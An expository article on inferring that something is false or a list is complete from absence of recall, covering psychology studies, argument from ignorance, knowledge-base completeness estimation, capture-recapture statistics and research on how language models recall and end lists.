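*Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, a 1970s report by Collins, Warnock and colleagues, describes this kind of reasoning in people as the lack-of-knowledge inference. A person concludes that something is false because they would remember it if it were true. *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge* (Gentner and Collins, 1981) gives the example of a man who was certain that he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon, saying "It's not something that one would forget". Failing to remember a handshake with an undersecretary in the diplomatic corps would be much weaker evidence, unless the person was an expert in foreign affairs who would remember even minor diplomats.

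Gentner and Collins tested both factors, the importance of the item and the expertise of the person, on 14 undergraduates. The students read short scenarios and rated how likely something was, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, someone has seen an oriole and a starling, and the students rated whether that person had ever seen a robin. In another version, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but not a robin, and the students rated the chance that she had seen one and forgotten it. Some versions described her as knowledgeable about birds, and others as a five-year-old who knew very little about them. Some also replaced the robin, the memorable item, with a less memorable wren.

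| Item | Mean rating with no information about memory | Mean rating when the person doesn't remember it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorable (robin) | 2.39 | −0.97 |
| Less memorable (wren) | 0.12 | −0.59 |

Not remembering lowered the rating by 3.36 points for memorable items and by 0.71 for the others. The mean rating was also lower when an expert didn't remember the item (−1.46) than when a novice didn't (−0.10, close to neutral).

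These ratings fit the formula well. Most people have seen a robin, so p is high, but most would also remember it, so r is high as well. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.95 for the robin, the formula gives 31%. With 0.5 for both values for the wren, it gives 33%. The robin starts out far more likely and ends up slightly less likely, as it did in the students' ratings. (The final difference between −0.97 and −0.59 was not statistically significant, although the difference between the two drops was.)

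Part of the drop may come from the wording, since only the second kind of question mentioned forgetting. The wording can't explain the gap between experts and novices, because the question was the same in both versions. The study measured what 14 students believed about other people's memories but did not test whether those beliefs were accurate.

Gentner and Collins then asked how people judge expertise when nobody tells them who is an expert. They suspected that people judge it by how many similar things someone can recall. If so, someone who recalls seeing five zoo animals, but not an elephant, would have better reason to deny having seen an elephant than someone who recalls only two. A second experiment with 14 other students found the opposite. Failing to recall the item lowered the mean rating by 1.32 points when the person recalled two similar items, but by only 0.63 when they recalled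 five.

Gentner and Collins considered several explanations. A person who has seen five similar animals is more likely to have seen a sixth, but this effect raised the ratings by only 0.15 points when memory wasn't mentioned, too little to account for the result. The students may have known that recalling many items can get in the way of recalling another. Or the longer list may have drawn their attention to the animals and away from the state of the person's memory. This last explanation fits more of the data. Gentner and Collins also caution that judging one's own memory directly might work differently. The experiment doesn't establish how people estimate their own r, but it gives no support to the simplest theory, that they count the related things they can recall.

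### The argument from ignorance

The argument from ignorance, a close relative of the lack-of-knowledge inference, concludes that something is true because nobody has proved it false, or false because nobody has proved it true. It goes back to John Locke, and logic textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy. The standard example is "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". But "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" can be a good argument if people have looked for them properly. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments and that other arguments of the same kind are legitimate.

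*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) sets out the mathematics for the drug example. A test's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a toxic effect if the drug is toxic, and its selectivity is the probability that it finds nothing if the drug is harmless. Sensitivity corresponds to r, and the formula for failed recall is the special case in which selectivity is 1. Negative evidence about ghosts is weak because our tests for ghosts have almost no sensitivity. People also have a low prior belief in ghosts, which makes an argument for their existence even harder to accept.

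Many philosophers instead explain the fallacy as an illegitimate attempt to shift the burden of proof. Whoever claims that ghosts exist should give a reason, and the listener doesn't have to refute them. Hahn and colleagues reply that negative evidence is sometimes a good reason, and giving a good reason meets the burden. The burden-of-proof explanation therefore needs an independent account of why the evidence about ghosts is bad, and sensitivity and prior belief supply one.

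In one experiment, 73 students and staff read dialogues on subjects such as privatising public transport and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. Arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.58 and those from an unreliable one 3.21. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, a much smaller difference. This is encouraging, because the quality of the source should matter more than whether the argument is phrased negatively.

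Hahn and colleagues also treat the closed-world assumption as a matter of degree. Suppose someone asks the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and the organiser answers that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This is no evidence that Smith is coming if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, and proof that he is if everybody has. In between, confidence that he is coming should rise with the share of people who have replied. If Smith was equally likely to come or stay away beforehand, and 80% of replies are in, the formula leaves a 17% chance that he will stay away.

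That calculation assumes that people who aren't coming reply as often as everyone else. If they reply less often, r is below 80% and silence is weaker evidence. For memory, likewise, r has to be the chance of recalling this kind of item, and the overall quality of the speaker's memory can be a poor guide to that chance.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

People learn most of what they know about the world from others, so their r depends on more than their own memory. Someone who has heard nothing about the Eiffel Tower collapsing can conclude that it is still standing. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examines this kind of reasoning in his chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), and calls what makes it reasonable "coverage". In the philosopher Neil Levy's restatement in *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (2026), the community must contain informants who would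 quickly discover and report such a fact, and their reports must reach the person who relies on them.

r is the probability that all of these conditions hold. Suppose that reporters discover the fact, they publish it, the report reaches the listener, and the listener remembers it, each with probability 0.9 given the steps before it. Then r = 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With p = 0.3, a 13% chance remains that the thing is true, even though each step was likely. The words "by now" matter too, because news of an event from an hour ago may not have reached anyone yet.

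One objection is that people misjudge their own coverage. Goldberg's *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, a 2022 newspaper column, describes a well-informed friend who refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news had given it little attention. Goldberg sees the same mistake in people who still expect thorough local news after many local outlets have closed, and in a viewer who dismisses reports on climate change because Fox News hasn't carried them. Overestimating coverage makes people underestimate the remaining risk. With p = 0.3, someone who believes that r is 0.95 when it is really 0.5 will put that risk at 2% when it is 18%.

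Goldberg offers no firm rule for avoiding this, but recommends checking the assumptions behind the inference: that the facts are easy to observe, that competent reporters would succeed in publishing them, and that the reports would turn up in one's daily routine.

Levy narrows the claim, arguing that coverage protects only beliefs about the broad outline of prominent matters. A layperson who sees a video claiming that the Santorini volcano erupted around 2500 BCE, and not around 1600 BCE as archaeologists had thought, can't dismiss it on the grounds that the news hasn't reported it, since few outlets would report a change of expert opinion on the subject. The same goes for a tiny revision to an estimate of future warming, even though the climate is constantly in the news.

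Levy also concedes that people can wrongly believe they have coverage. Dismissing a good objection to bad science may feel no different from dismissing a bad objection to good science. Levy replies that support from coverage depends on whether the informants and channels are reliable, whether or not the person can verify it. Since everyone has to trust others for most of what they know, Levy thinks we must learn to live with this. The reply is reasonable as an account of when a belief is justified, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether to say "no", who needs some evidence of how good their coverage is.

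### Signals that an entry is complete

*Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* tested two signals of completeness that resemble "I would have known". The popularity signal treats an entry as complete if its subject is well known, on the theory that editors would have added anything missing about Albert Einstein. The no-change signal treats a list as complete if it did not change between an older and a newer version of the knowledge base.

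*Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* compared three measures of popularity: the number of facts in the entry, the length of the subject's English Wikipedia article and the number of links to that article. The number of facts tracked completeness best, so the paper counted the top 5% of subjects by that measure as popular. For the no-change signal, it compared the oldest and newest versions of YAGO, a knowledge base built largely from Wikipedia. A program then combined these signals with others, such as whether a person with a recorded place of death also has a date of death. It learned rules from examples that crowd workers had labelled complete or incomplete.

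Razniewski and colleagues report in their survey that, in tests on YAGO and Wikidata, popularity predicted completeness with high precision but low recall. Entries for popular subjects were usually complete, but so were many entries for less popular ones. A system that answered "no" only about popular subjects would therefore seldom over-close, but it would often under-close, answering "unknown" about many obscure people whose entries have no gaps.

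Combining the signals worked much better, giving an F1 score (which balances precision and recall) of 90% to 100% on nine of the ten properties tested. Some of these were easy, such as place of birth, where one correct value makes the entry complete. For the tenth property, spouses, it was still hard to predict whether the knowledge base had listed them all, probably because one recorded marriage reveals little about whether there were others.

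The no-change signal is ambiguous, because a list can stop growing either when it is complete or when nobody is updating it any more. Popularity helps to tell these cases apart, since an error in a famous person's entry is more likely to attract an editor.

### What a model would need to know about its own memory

For a language model without a search tool, r depends on different steps. Somebody must have written about the item, the text must have been in the training data, training must have stored the fact in the parameters, and the question must prompt the model to recall it. Any of these steps can fail without any sign in the answer.

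A single overall r for the model would not be enough. Suppose a model recalls 99% of the winners of a famous prize and 50% of the winners of a regional one, and is asked about a candidate for each with p = 0.3. If it recalls no win, the probability that the candidate won is about 0.4% for the famous prize and 18% for the regional one. Using the average r of 0.745 would give 10% for both. The model would then hedge about the famous prize, where it could have said "no", and understate the chance that the regional candidate had won.

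So a model would need estimates of r that vary with the topic, how well known the item is, and its date. Researchers can get these estimates by asking the model for lists they already have in full and counting what it leaves out. The knowledge-base signals suggest which differences to look for. The signers of the US Declaration of Independence are much discussed, and the group has not grown since 1776, so all of them predate the training cutoff. This year's winners of a regional prize are discussed much less, and some may have been named after the cutoff.

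The value of r also depends on how the question is asked. A model might omit a name when asked for a list but still answer correctly when asked about that person directly, so a high r on direct questions doesn't justify adding "and that is all" to a list. The right caveat depends on whether the omissions share a cause. A list that could be missing any of thirty items, each independently, needs a general caveat, but if the gap is known, such as everything after 2024, giving the date is enough.

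## Estimating how much a list leaves out

Researchers can measure a model's recall directly only when they have the full list. For most questions nobody has one, but two incomplete lists can give an estimate, because their overlap depends on how much each leaves out. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, and researchers now apply the same statistics to knowledge bases and language models.

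### Two lists and their overlap

Suppose two people independently list the films of an author's books. One names 20 films and the other 18, and 15 films appear on both lists, so together they have named 20 + 18 − 15 = 23 different films. The second list can serve as a test of the first. The first list contains 15 of the 18 films on the second, or 83%. If it also contains 83% of all the films, the total is 20/0.83, or 24, and both people have missed one film. For lists of n₁ and n₂ items that share m, the estimate is

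total = n₁ × n₂ / m

This method is called mark and recapture. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate it with a pond of 18 fish. A biologist catches seven, marks them and puts them back. The next day 40% of the catch is marked, which suggests that the original seven are 40% of the fish in the pond and that it holds about 17.

A small overlap makes the estimate unstable. If the two lists of films shared three titles, the estimate would be 120, and with two it would be 180.

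The method also rests on four assumptions. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a paper on deaths in the Gaza conflict, states them for the two-list case. The population must stay the same between the two lists. Every member must have the same nonzero chance of appearing on a given list. Appearing on one list must not affect the chance of appearing on the other. Nobody may confuse one member with another.

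Lists from a language model can easily violate these assumptions. If a user asks "any others?" in the same conversation, the model will avoid repeating items, so the second list shares nothing with the first and the formula divides by zero. The lists should at least come from separate conversations. Invented items can also distort the estimate. Two invented films would lengthen the second list to 20 without adding to the overlap, raising the estimate from 24 to 27. If the lists gave one shared film under different titles, the apparent overlap would fall to 14 and the estimate would rise to 26.

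### What items seen only once reveal

With many lists, or one long record of mentions, we can use more information than a single overlap. Let n be the number of mentions and f₁ the number of items mentioned exactly once, known as singletons. The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that f₁/n estimates the probability that the next mention will be of a new item.

To see why, remove one mention at random. With probability f₁/n, it was the only mention of its item, so that item would have been new to someone who had seen all the other mentions. If every item is equally likely to come up, the items seen so far make up a share 1 − f₁/n of the total, which gives

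total = D / (1 − f₁/n)

If a record of 200 mentions covers 40 distinct items, 20 of them singletons, then f₁/n is 10% and the estimated total is 40/0.9, or about 44, so roughly four items are missing. With no singletons, the estimate would be 40, the number already seen. If every mention were a singleton, the formula would divide by zero and give no finite estimate.

The formula's estimate can be far too low when some items are more likely to come up than others, as is usually the case. *The Statistical Compass* (Cui, 2026) retells the example of estimating how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His known works run to about 885,000 words. They contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear only once, so f₁/n is only 1.6% and the formula puts his vocabulary at about 32,100, some 500 more than he used. In 1976, the statisticians Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted concluded that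 he knew at least 35,000 words he never used. A further page of Shakespeare would contain few new words even if he knew thousands more, because rare words take up very little text.

Anne Chao's estimator makes better use of the rare items by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number seen, where f₁ is the number of items seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Shakespeare used 14,376 words once and 4,343 twice, so the estimator adds about 23,800 words. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to estimate how many useful pieces of prompt text remain undiscovered, and treats the result as a minimum.

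Small samples of a model's answers are especially likely to be incomplete. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) studies how many different meanings a model's answers to one question can have. Under a simple assumption about how common each meaning is, a sample of ten answers should miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four.

### A test on Wikidata

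Luggen, Difallah and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, tested such estimators on eight Wikidata classes whose total size they could find elsewhere. They used six years of edits as the record of mentions, and counted an item as seen once for each 30-day period in which at least one edit referred to it.

The table compares the real shortfall with the one that the formula D/(1 − f₁/n) implied over roughly the last four months. Both are percentages of the number of items already in Wikidata.

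| Class | In Wikidata | Outside total | Real shortfall | Estimated shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech municipalities | 6,256 | 6,258 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Van Gogh paintings | 848 | 864 | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Skyscrapers | 4,222 | 4,669 | 11% | 11% |
| Volcanoes | 1,273 | 1,500 | 18% | 7% |
| Hospitals | 10,215 | 12,090 | 18% | 8% |
| Video game consoles | 144 | 184 | 28% | 4% |
| Mexican cathedrals | 63 | 93 | 48% | 2% |
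| Mountains | 444,222 | 1,000,809 | 125% | 33% |

The formula worked well for skyscrapers and municipalities, but its estimates were too low for the other six classes. Cathedrals are the most worrying case, because the estimate implied that about one was missing when 30 were. The record held 387 sightings of only 63 cathedrals, about six each. Editors kept returning to existing entries, which made the class look almost complete. Razniewski and colleagues warn more generally that the samples have to come from the real world, not from what the knowledge base has already captured.

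Luggen and colleagues also measured the average error over the whole edit history, giving more weight to later months. By this measure, the formula still came closer to the outside total in all eight classes than a plain count of the entries did, and two other estimators performed even better. They suggest judging a class complete only if the estimate and the count differ by less than 0.1%. Of the classes in the table, only the municipalities meet this standard.

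The method overestimated the total when someone added many items at once. A bulk upload creates many singletons, and for a while the estimate for Van Gogh's paintings exceeded the true number. One remedy is to cap the number of singletons used in the formula.

Razniewski and colleagues count five of the eight classes as converging on the true number, which is more favorable than the shortfalls in the table suggest. They add that such experiments are hard to judge because too few classes have a known total. Some of the totals are also doubtful, and Luggen and colleagues call the one for mountains only suggestive.

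### KnowSum: counting what a model could still name

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the same idea to language models. Their method, KnowSum, estimates how many items of some kind a model could name, including those it hasn't named yet. It has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times. For theorems, Li and colleagues sent 30,000 requests for 20 theorems each, and for diseases 3,000 requests for 50 each.
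2. Check every answer against an outside source and discard the invalid ones. For theorems the sources were Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, and for diseases a catalogue called the Human Disease Ontology.
3. Merge duplicates, so that "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem" count as one item.
4. Count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Use those counts to predict how many new items would turn up if the questioning went on for 100 times as long.

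The last step is a refinement of a formula by Good and G. H. Toulmin. If sampling continues for t times as long as it has already run, their formula predicts this number of new items:

f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

The estimator works well for t = 1, which doubles the sample, but *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that it can become unstable for larger t. At t = 100, changing f₃ by one changes the estimate by a million. KnowSum therefore shrinks the weights of the later terms and ignores items that appeared more than six to ten times.

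The table gives the results for five of the nine models. "Share" is the number of items named divided by the estimated total.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share | Diseases named | Estimated total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
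| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 213 | 686 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 763 | 763 | 100% |

All nine models are now old, so the counts are weak evidence about current systems. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but its estimated total was lower because more of ChatGPT-4o's theorems appeared only rarely in its answers. The models often repeated items such as the Pythagorean theorem and Alzheimer's disease, and produced less common ones only occasionally.

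Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge. That range covers all their experiments, including document searches and open-ended questions, but it fits the theorem results poorly, because seven of the nine models named more than half of the theorems they were estimated to know. "Knowledge" here means only the ability to produce a valid name, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name isn't the same as understanding it.

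To test their estimates, Li and colleagues hid part of the theorem answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was never more than three times as large as the visible part. The test therefore doesn't show whether the published totals are accurate, because they are extrapolated by a factor of 100, from 600,000 requested theorems to 60 million more.

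Some of the totals contradict one another. Li and colleagues separately estimated how many anatomical diseases (those of particular parts of the body) each model could name. For Mistral 7B, they estimated 1,723 anatomical diseases but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. The second figure should include the first, so at least one estimate is badly wrong.

### What a model can say and what exists

Even a perfect estimate from repeated sampling would give only the number of items a model can produce, while a user who asks for all the diseases of some kind wants to know how many exist.

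Qwen2.5 7B named 763 diseases, and KnowSum estimated that it had none left to name. The Human Disease Ontology lists 11,872, so the model had apparently run out after about 6% of them. In the same experiment, LLaMA-3 70B named 1,777 diseases, at least 1,014 of which Qwen never mentioned. If Qwen had called its list complete because it had no more diseases to name, it would have been wrong.

The estimator can't detect such a gap. Suppose 100 items exist, and a model names each of 60 well-known ones with probability 0.9 and never names the other 40. Two lists from this model will contain about 54 items each and share about 49. Mark and recapture then gives an estimate of 60, which is the number of items the model can name and leaves out the other 40. More lists from the same model would give the same estimate.

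The estimate is hardly better if the obscure items come up occasionally. If each of the 40 has a 0.1 probability of appearing in a list, the two lists contain about 58 items each and share 49. Together they name 67 different items. The estimated total is 69, which implies that two items are missing, when the actual number is 33.

In both cases, the two lists tend to miss the same items. An item on one list is likely to be well known, which makes it likely to be on the other list too. The overlap is therefore larger than it would be for independent lists, which lowers the estimate of how many items are missing. We should expect this dependence between two answers from one model because they come from the same parameters, and starting a new conversation doesn't remove it.

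The number of items a model "can say" depends partly on how it is asked. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions, requests for longer lists, and sampling settings that gave unlikely words a better chance all raised both the number of theorems named and the estimated total. Spangher and colleagues note a corresponding limit in their own estimates, which cover only what their sampling process has yet to draw, not what another process might find.

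### An audit of repeated queries

A high recovery rate can hide the same problem. Żatuchin (2026), in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, asked six AI systems 50 buying questions, such as "What is the best CRM for small businesses?" Each system answered every question 15 times, always in a new conversation, and Żatuchin counted the organisations mentioned in the 4,500 answers.

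Ten answers typically contained 93% to 95% of the organisations named across all 15. Those 15 answers are only a larger sample, and nobody knows what a sixteenth would add, so the result doesn't show that ten queries find about 93% of what the model would recommend. The measure is also bound to be fairly high. It would average 67% even if no two answers named the same organisation, because an organisation that appears in just one of the 15 answers has a two-in-three chance of being in a random ten.

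After 15 answers to each question, there were still signs of missing items. For the five systems without a search tool, 43 to 46 of the 50 questions had at least one organisation that only one answer mentioned. The 15th answer added a new organisation for 9 to 11 of the questions.

Sonar, the one system that searched the web, looked complete by another measure. Its median ratio of organisations found to the total estimated by Chao's method was 1.00, although 32 of its 50 questions still had organisations that appeared only once. The ratio was this high partly because the version of the formula that Żatuchin used adds nothing to the count when exactly one organisation appears once and none appears exactly twice, as happened for 12 of Sonar's questions.

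The counts also depended on how the names were extracted. The original procedure dropped many single-word names that occurred only once among the answers to a question, including some of the rare items that these estimates depend on. For example, it dropped GoHighLevel, which an answer about customer-management software had listed in a table. When Żatuchin had an AI classifier recheck all the candidate names, the typical number of organisations per question for the Mistral system rose from 31 to 40.5, and its ten-answer recovery fell from 94% to 90%.

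Comparing different systems reveals gaps that asking one system repeatedly can't. The six systems together named a median of 38.5 organisations per question, and the best single system covered 83% of the combined list. But systems trained on much the same web pages can miss the same organisations, so even the combined list can't be treated as complete. Żatuchin, who runs a company that sells audits of this kind, says that the results establish neither an exhaustive list nor a general rule for when to stop asking.

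### When the estimate is too high

Two lists can also overlap less than independent ones would, and then mark and recapture overestimates the total. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, describe a case from their earlier work on citations inside mathematics textbooks. One program found citations by label, such as "Theorem 3.2", and another found them by the theorem's name. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label also turned up in the search by name. Under mark and recapture, an overlap this small would imply that the two searches together had found only about a third of all the citations.

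But an author who has given a theorem's label doesn't need to give its name too. A citation on one list was therefore less likely to be on the other, and the small overlap was weak evidence of how many citations both programs had missed. Two prompts can produce the same effect. If one is for the best-known items and the other is for lesser-known ones, the model's two lists will hardly overlap, even if together they include every item.

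False items push the estimate up too. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this on a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where the compiled files give a full record of which parts of the proof use which others. In a sample of 1,000 files, that record showed 74,660 uses of something from another file. A simple text search proposed 14,704 such uses, of which 12,025 were real. With the full record as the other list, the formula gives

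74,660 × 14,704 / 12,025 ≈ 91,300

which is 22% too high. The usual 95% confidence interval ran from 90,654 to 91,930, so it was narrow and missed the true number by a wide margin. Such an interval allows for chance variation between samples but not for wrong matches. KnowSum's second step, which discards invalid answers, matters for this reason: every invented disease that appeared only once would have counted as evidence of more diseases to come.

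A user who sees only the estimate can't tell whether it is too high or too low. It is too low when the lists tend to miss the same items, and too high when they contain invented items or unmerged duplicates, or overlap less than independent lists would. When the lists all come from one model, and the items have been checked and duplicates merged, shared omissions are the more likely problem, so it is safer to read the estimate as a minimum.

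### "Probably a few missing" and "these are all"

Suppose none of these problems affects the two lists of films, so they are independent and every film is equally easy to remember. If 23 films existed, lists of 20 and 18 would have a 46% chance of sharing exactly 15. The chance would also be 46% if 24 existed, but 32% for 25 and 20% for 26. The overlap is therefore just as likely if the combined list of 23 films is complete as if it is missing one, and it doesn't rule out two or three missing films.

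More lists would help under these ideal conditions. If each list independently had an 80% chance of including each film, four lists together would have a 96% chance of including all 24 films, which would be good support for "all". But this holds only if the 80% applies to every film, and nobody can check that from the lists for a film that never appears on them.

If the estimated total is higher than the number of films found, that is a good reason not to say "all". The estimate supports an answer such as "I found 23 films, and there are probably a few more", provided that someone has removed the invented titles and merged the duplicates. If the estimate equals the count, it supports only a claim about the search, such as "asking again has stopped turning up new titles". Saying "these are all the films" requires evidence from outside the lists, such as a published total that matches the count.

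## How a language model recalls a list and where it falls short

An item can be missing from a language model's list because training never stored it in the parameters, because the model didn't recall it in response to the question, or because the model ended the list too early. Repeating the question, as KnowSum does, can recover some of the missing items but doesn't explain why the first answer omitted them, so researchers have tested storage, recall and stopping separately.

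### Facts that a model has stored but can't retrieve

The English rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that can't name the band when asked who debuted there may never have learned the fact, or it may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it from that question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the two cases for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using 13 models.

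To test whether a model had stored a fact, researchers gave it the Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer appears and had it complete the sentence. For Oasis, the text broke off after "played their first gig on 14 August 1991 at". In a second version, a direct question replaced the unfinished sentence. Each model answered eight times, and a fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable answers to either version were right.

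The retrieval test left out the article and consisted of four questions. Two asked, in different words, where Oasis played its first gig. The other two asked the reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A model passed only if it answered each question correctly more than half the time. Models took this test both with reasoning (writing intermediate text before answering) and without it. The storage test never allowed reasoning, because a model might use it to work out a fact it hadn't stored.

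The table gives the results for four models, as percentages of all the facts.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved without reasoning | Retrieved only with reasoning | Stored but never retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |

The two strongest models had stored nearly all the facts, but without reasoning they failed to retrieve between a quarter and a third of them. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't retrieve directly, and at most 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has already stored, which is plausible because none of these facts takes several steps to work out.

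The gap between storage and retrieval depends partly on how the two are defined. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as retrieved only if it passes all four. The facts come from Wikipedia, which developers use heavily in training, so a model may have stored a much smaller share of the facts in, say, a local newspaper.

Retrieval was much worse for obscure facts. GPT-5 had stored 98% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 91% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it retrieved 78% of the stored popular facts but only 53% of the stored obscure ones. Multiplying the share stored by the share retrieved gives a rough value for r, the chance that the model recalls something that is true. This is 0.77 for the popular facts and 0.48 for the obscure ones. If the model fails to recall something with a prior probability of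 30%, the formula for failed recall lowers its chance of being true to 9% for a popular topic and 18% for an obscure one. The second figure is the same as for the casual filmgoer. These values of r are probably too low for any single question, since a fact had to pass all four questions.

Reversed questions were harder too. GPT-5 retrieved 83% of its stored facts when the question ran in the same direction as the article, and 74% when it ran the other way. Multiple-choice questions removed this disadvantage. On those, GPT-5 got 86% of the direct questions right and 91% of the reversed ones, so it could often recognize a band it had failed to name. With reasoning, the gap on the open questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

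Calderon and colleagues tested only questions with one answer, but many list questions are reversed in the same sense. An article about John Bardeen says that he won the physics prize twice. The question "Who has won two Nobel Prizes?" gives the prizes, and the model has to recall his name. Unless the training text also contained a list of double winners, we should expect the model to have this difficulty with every winner, and more with the obscure ones.

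### From one item to the next

A model writes a list from left to right, and each choice depends on the text so far. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, express the probability that a model produces the items e₁ to eₖ and then stops as a product:

P(e₁) × P(e₂ | e₁) × … × P(eₖ | e₁, …, eₖ₋₁) × P(stop | e₁, …, eₖ)

The vertical bar means "given", and every term also depends on the question. Each term except the last represents a choice of the next item, where the model has to produce something that belongs on the list without repeating what is already there.

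Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, examined how two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, do this. They asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. Such models compute the next token in a series of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other part, called an MLP, processes the information at the current position. When Mistral lists films with Meryl Streep, the process runs roughly as follows:

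1. In the middle layers, attention carries information about Streep to the position where the next title will begin.
2. From the middle layers onward, the MLPs raise the scores of *The Devil Wears Prada*, *Sophie's Choice* and *Kramer vs. Kramer*, including any that the model has already listed.
3. From about the 28th layer, attention to the titles already on the list lowers their scores, and the MLPs lower them further.

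A title that isn't on the list yet then has the highest score, and the process starts again for the next one.

To find out which tokens mattered, Yan and Jia added noise to the subject's name or to the earlier answers, then restored parts of the computation one at a time. Restoring the most important parts raised the probability of the model's next answer by about 55 percentage points. In another test, they blocked attention to the earlier answers and found that these also help the model produce new ones, though less than the subject's name does. The first items on a list may therefore influence which others follow.

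Yan and Jia's finding that a model "promotes all answers" covers only the three answers the model eventually gave, because those were the ones whose scores they tracked. It doesn't show that the model brings up every correct answer. They analysed only cases in which all three answers were right, which was about 70% of the countries but only 10% to 15% of the artists and actors. Every prompt asked for exactly three items, so the study can't show how a model decides that a list is finished.

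### Why the list ends

In the basic text-generation loop, ending the list is one possible continuation, alongside each remaining name. Suppose a model has listed Curie, Pauling, Bardeen and Sanger as double Nobel winners, and it gives a probability of 60% to ending the list, 30% to Sharpless and 10% to everything else. Software that always picks the most probable continuation will end the list there, even though Sharpless, the most probable next name, is correct.

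Many systems pick each next word at random according to the model's probabilities, so even a small chance of stopping early adds up over a list. If a list has five correct names and the model has a 10% chance of stopping after each of the first four, its chance of reaching the fifth is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, even if it never picks a wrong name. It must then stop without adding a false sixth.

A model learns the probability of stopping in the same training as its other probabilities. That probability depends on where similar lists ended in the training text, how many items the user asked for and how the answer has gone so far. For some questions, this works well. Writers who list the planets nearly always list all eight, so a model that has learned to stop after Neptune will give a complete list. But writers who mention film adaptations of an author's books often name two or three and move on,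 and a model can learn to do the same. In both cases, the model stops without comparing its list with the actual set of planets or films.

### How complete the lists are

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions. Human annotators wrote the questions from Wikipedia tables, and each answer has three to ten items. One question asks which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. More complex questions also ask for details about each item, such as who received an award and whether they won it.

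To score an answer, a program pairs each item with the most similar one in the reference list, using each item at most once. A language model then judges whether the two items in a pair match. The score is F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The correct answer to the film question is *Vaselinetjie*, *Kanarie*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Gaia*. One model omitted *Kanarie* and added *Wonderlus*, a nominee that didn't win, so its precision, recall and F1 were all 75%. For a question about Dua Lipa's award nominations, a model gave two of the four correct items and nothing else. Its precision was 100%, its recall 50% and its F1 67%.

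Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 36.5%, with 44.5% on the simple questions and 24.9% on the complex ones. With reasoning, the best score was 60.7%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that model has no score without reasoning for comparison. The gains were smaller for the models that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested both ways. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 34.6% to 37.9% and GPT-5.4 mini from 27.0% to 36.2%.

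Giving the models the Wikipedia page the annotators had used helped far more. Claude Opus 4.6 rose to 84.7%, and Gemma 4 31B rose from 16.0% to 80.5%. The nine models in this test gained between 34 and 65 points. The models can therefore extract and format most of a list when given the facts. Even then, the best score was about 15 points short of perfect, and in practice a search tool would first have to find the right page.

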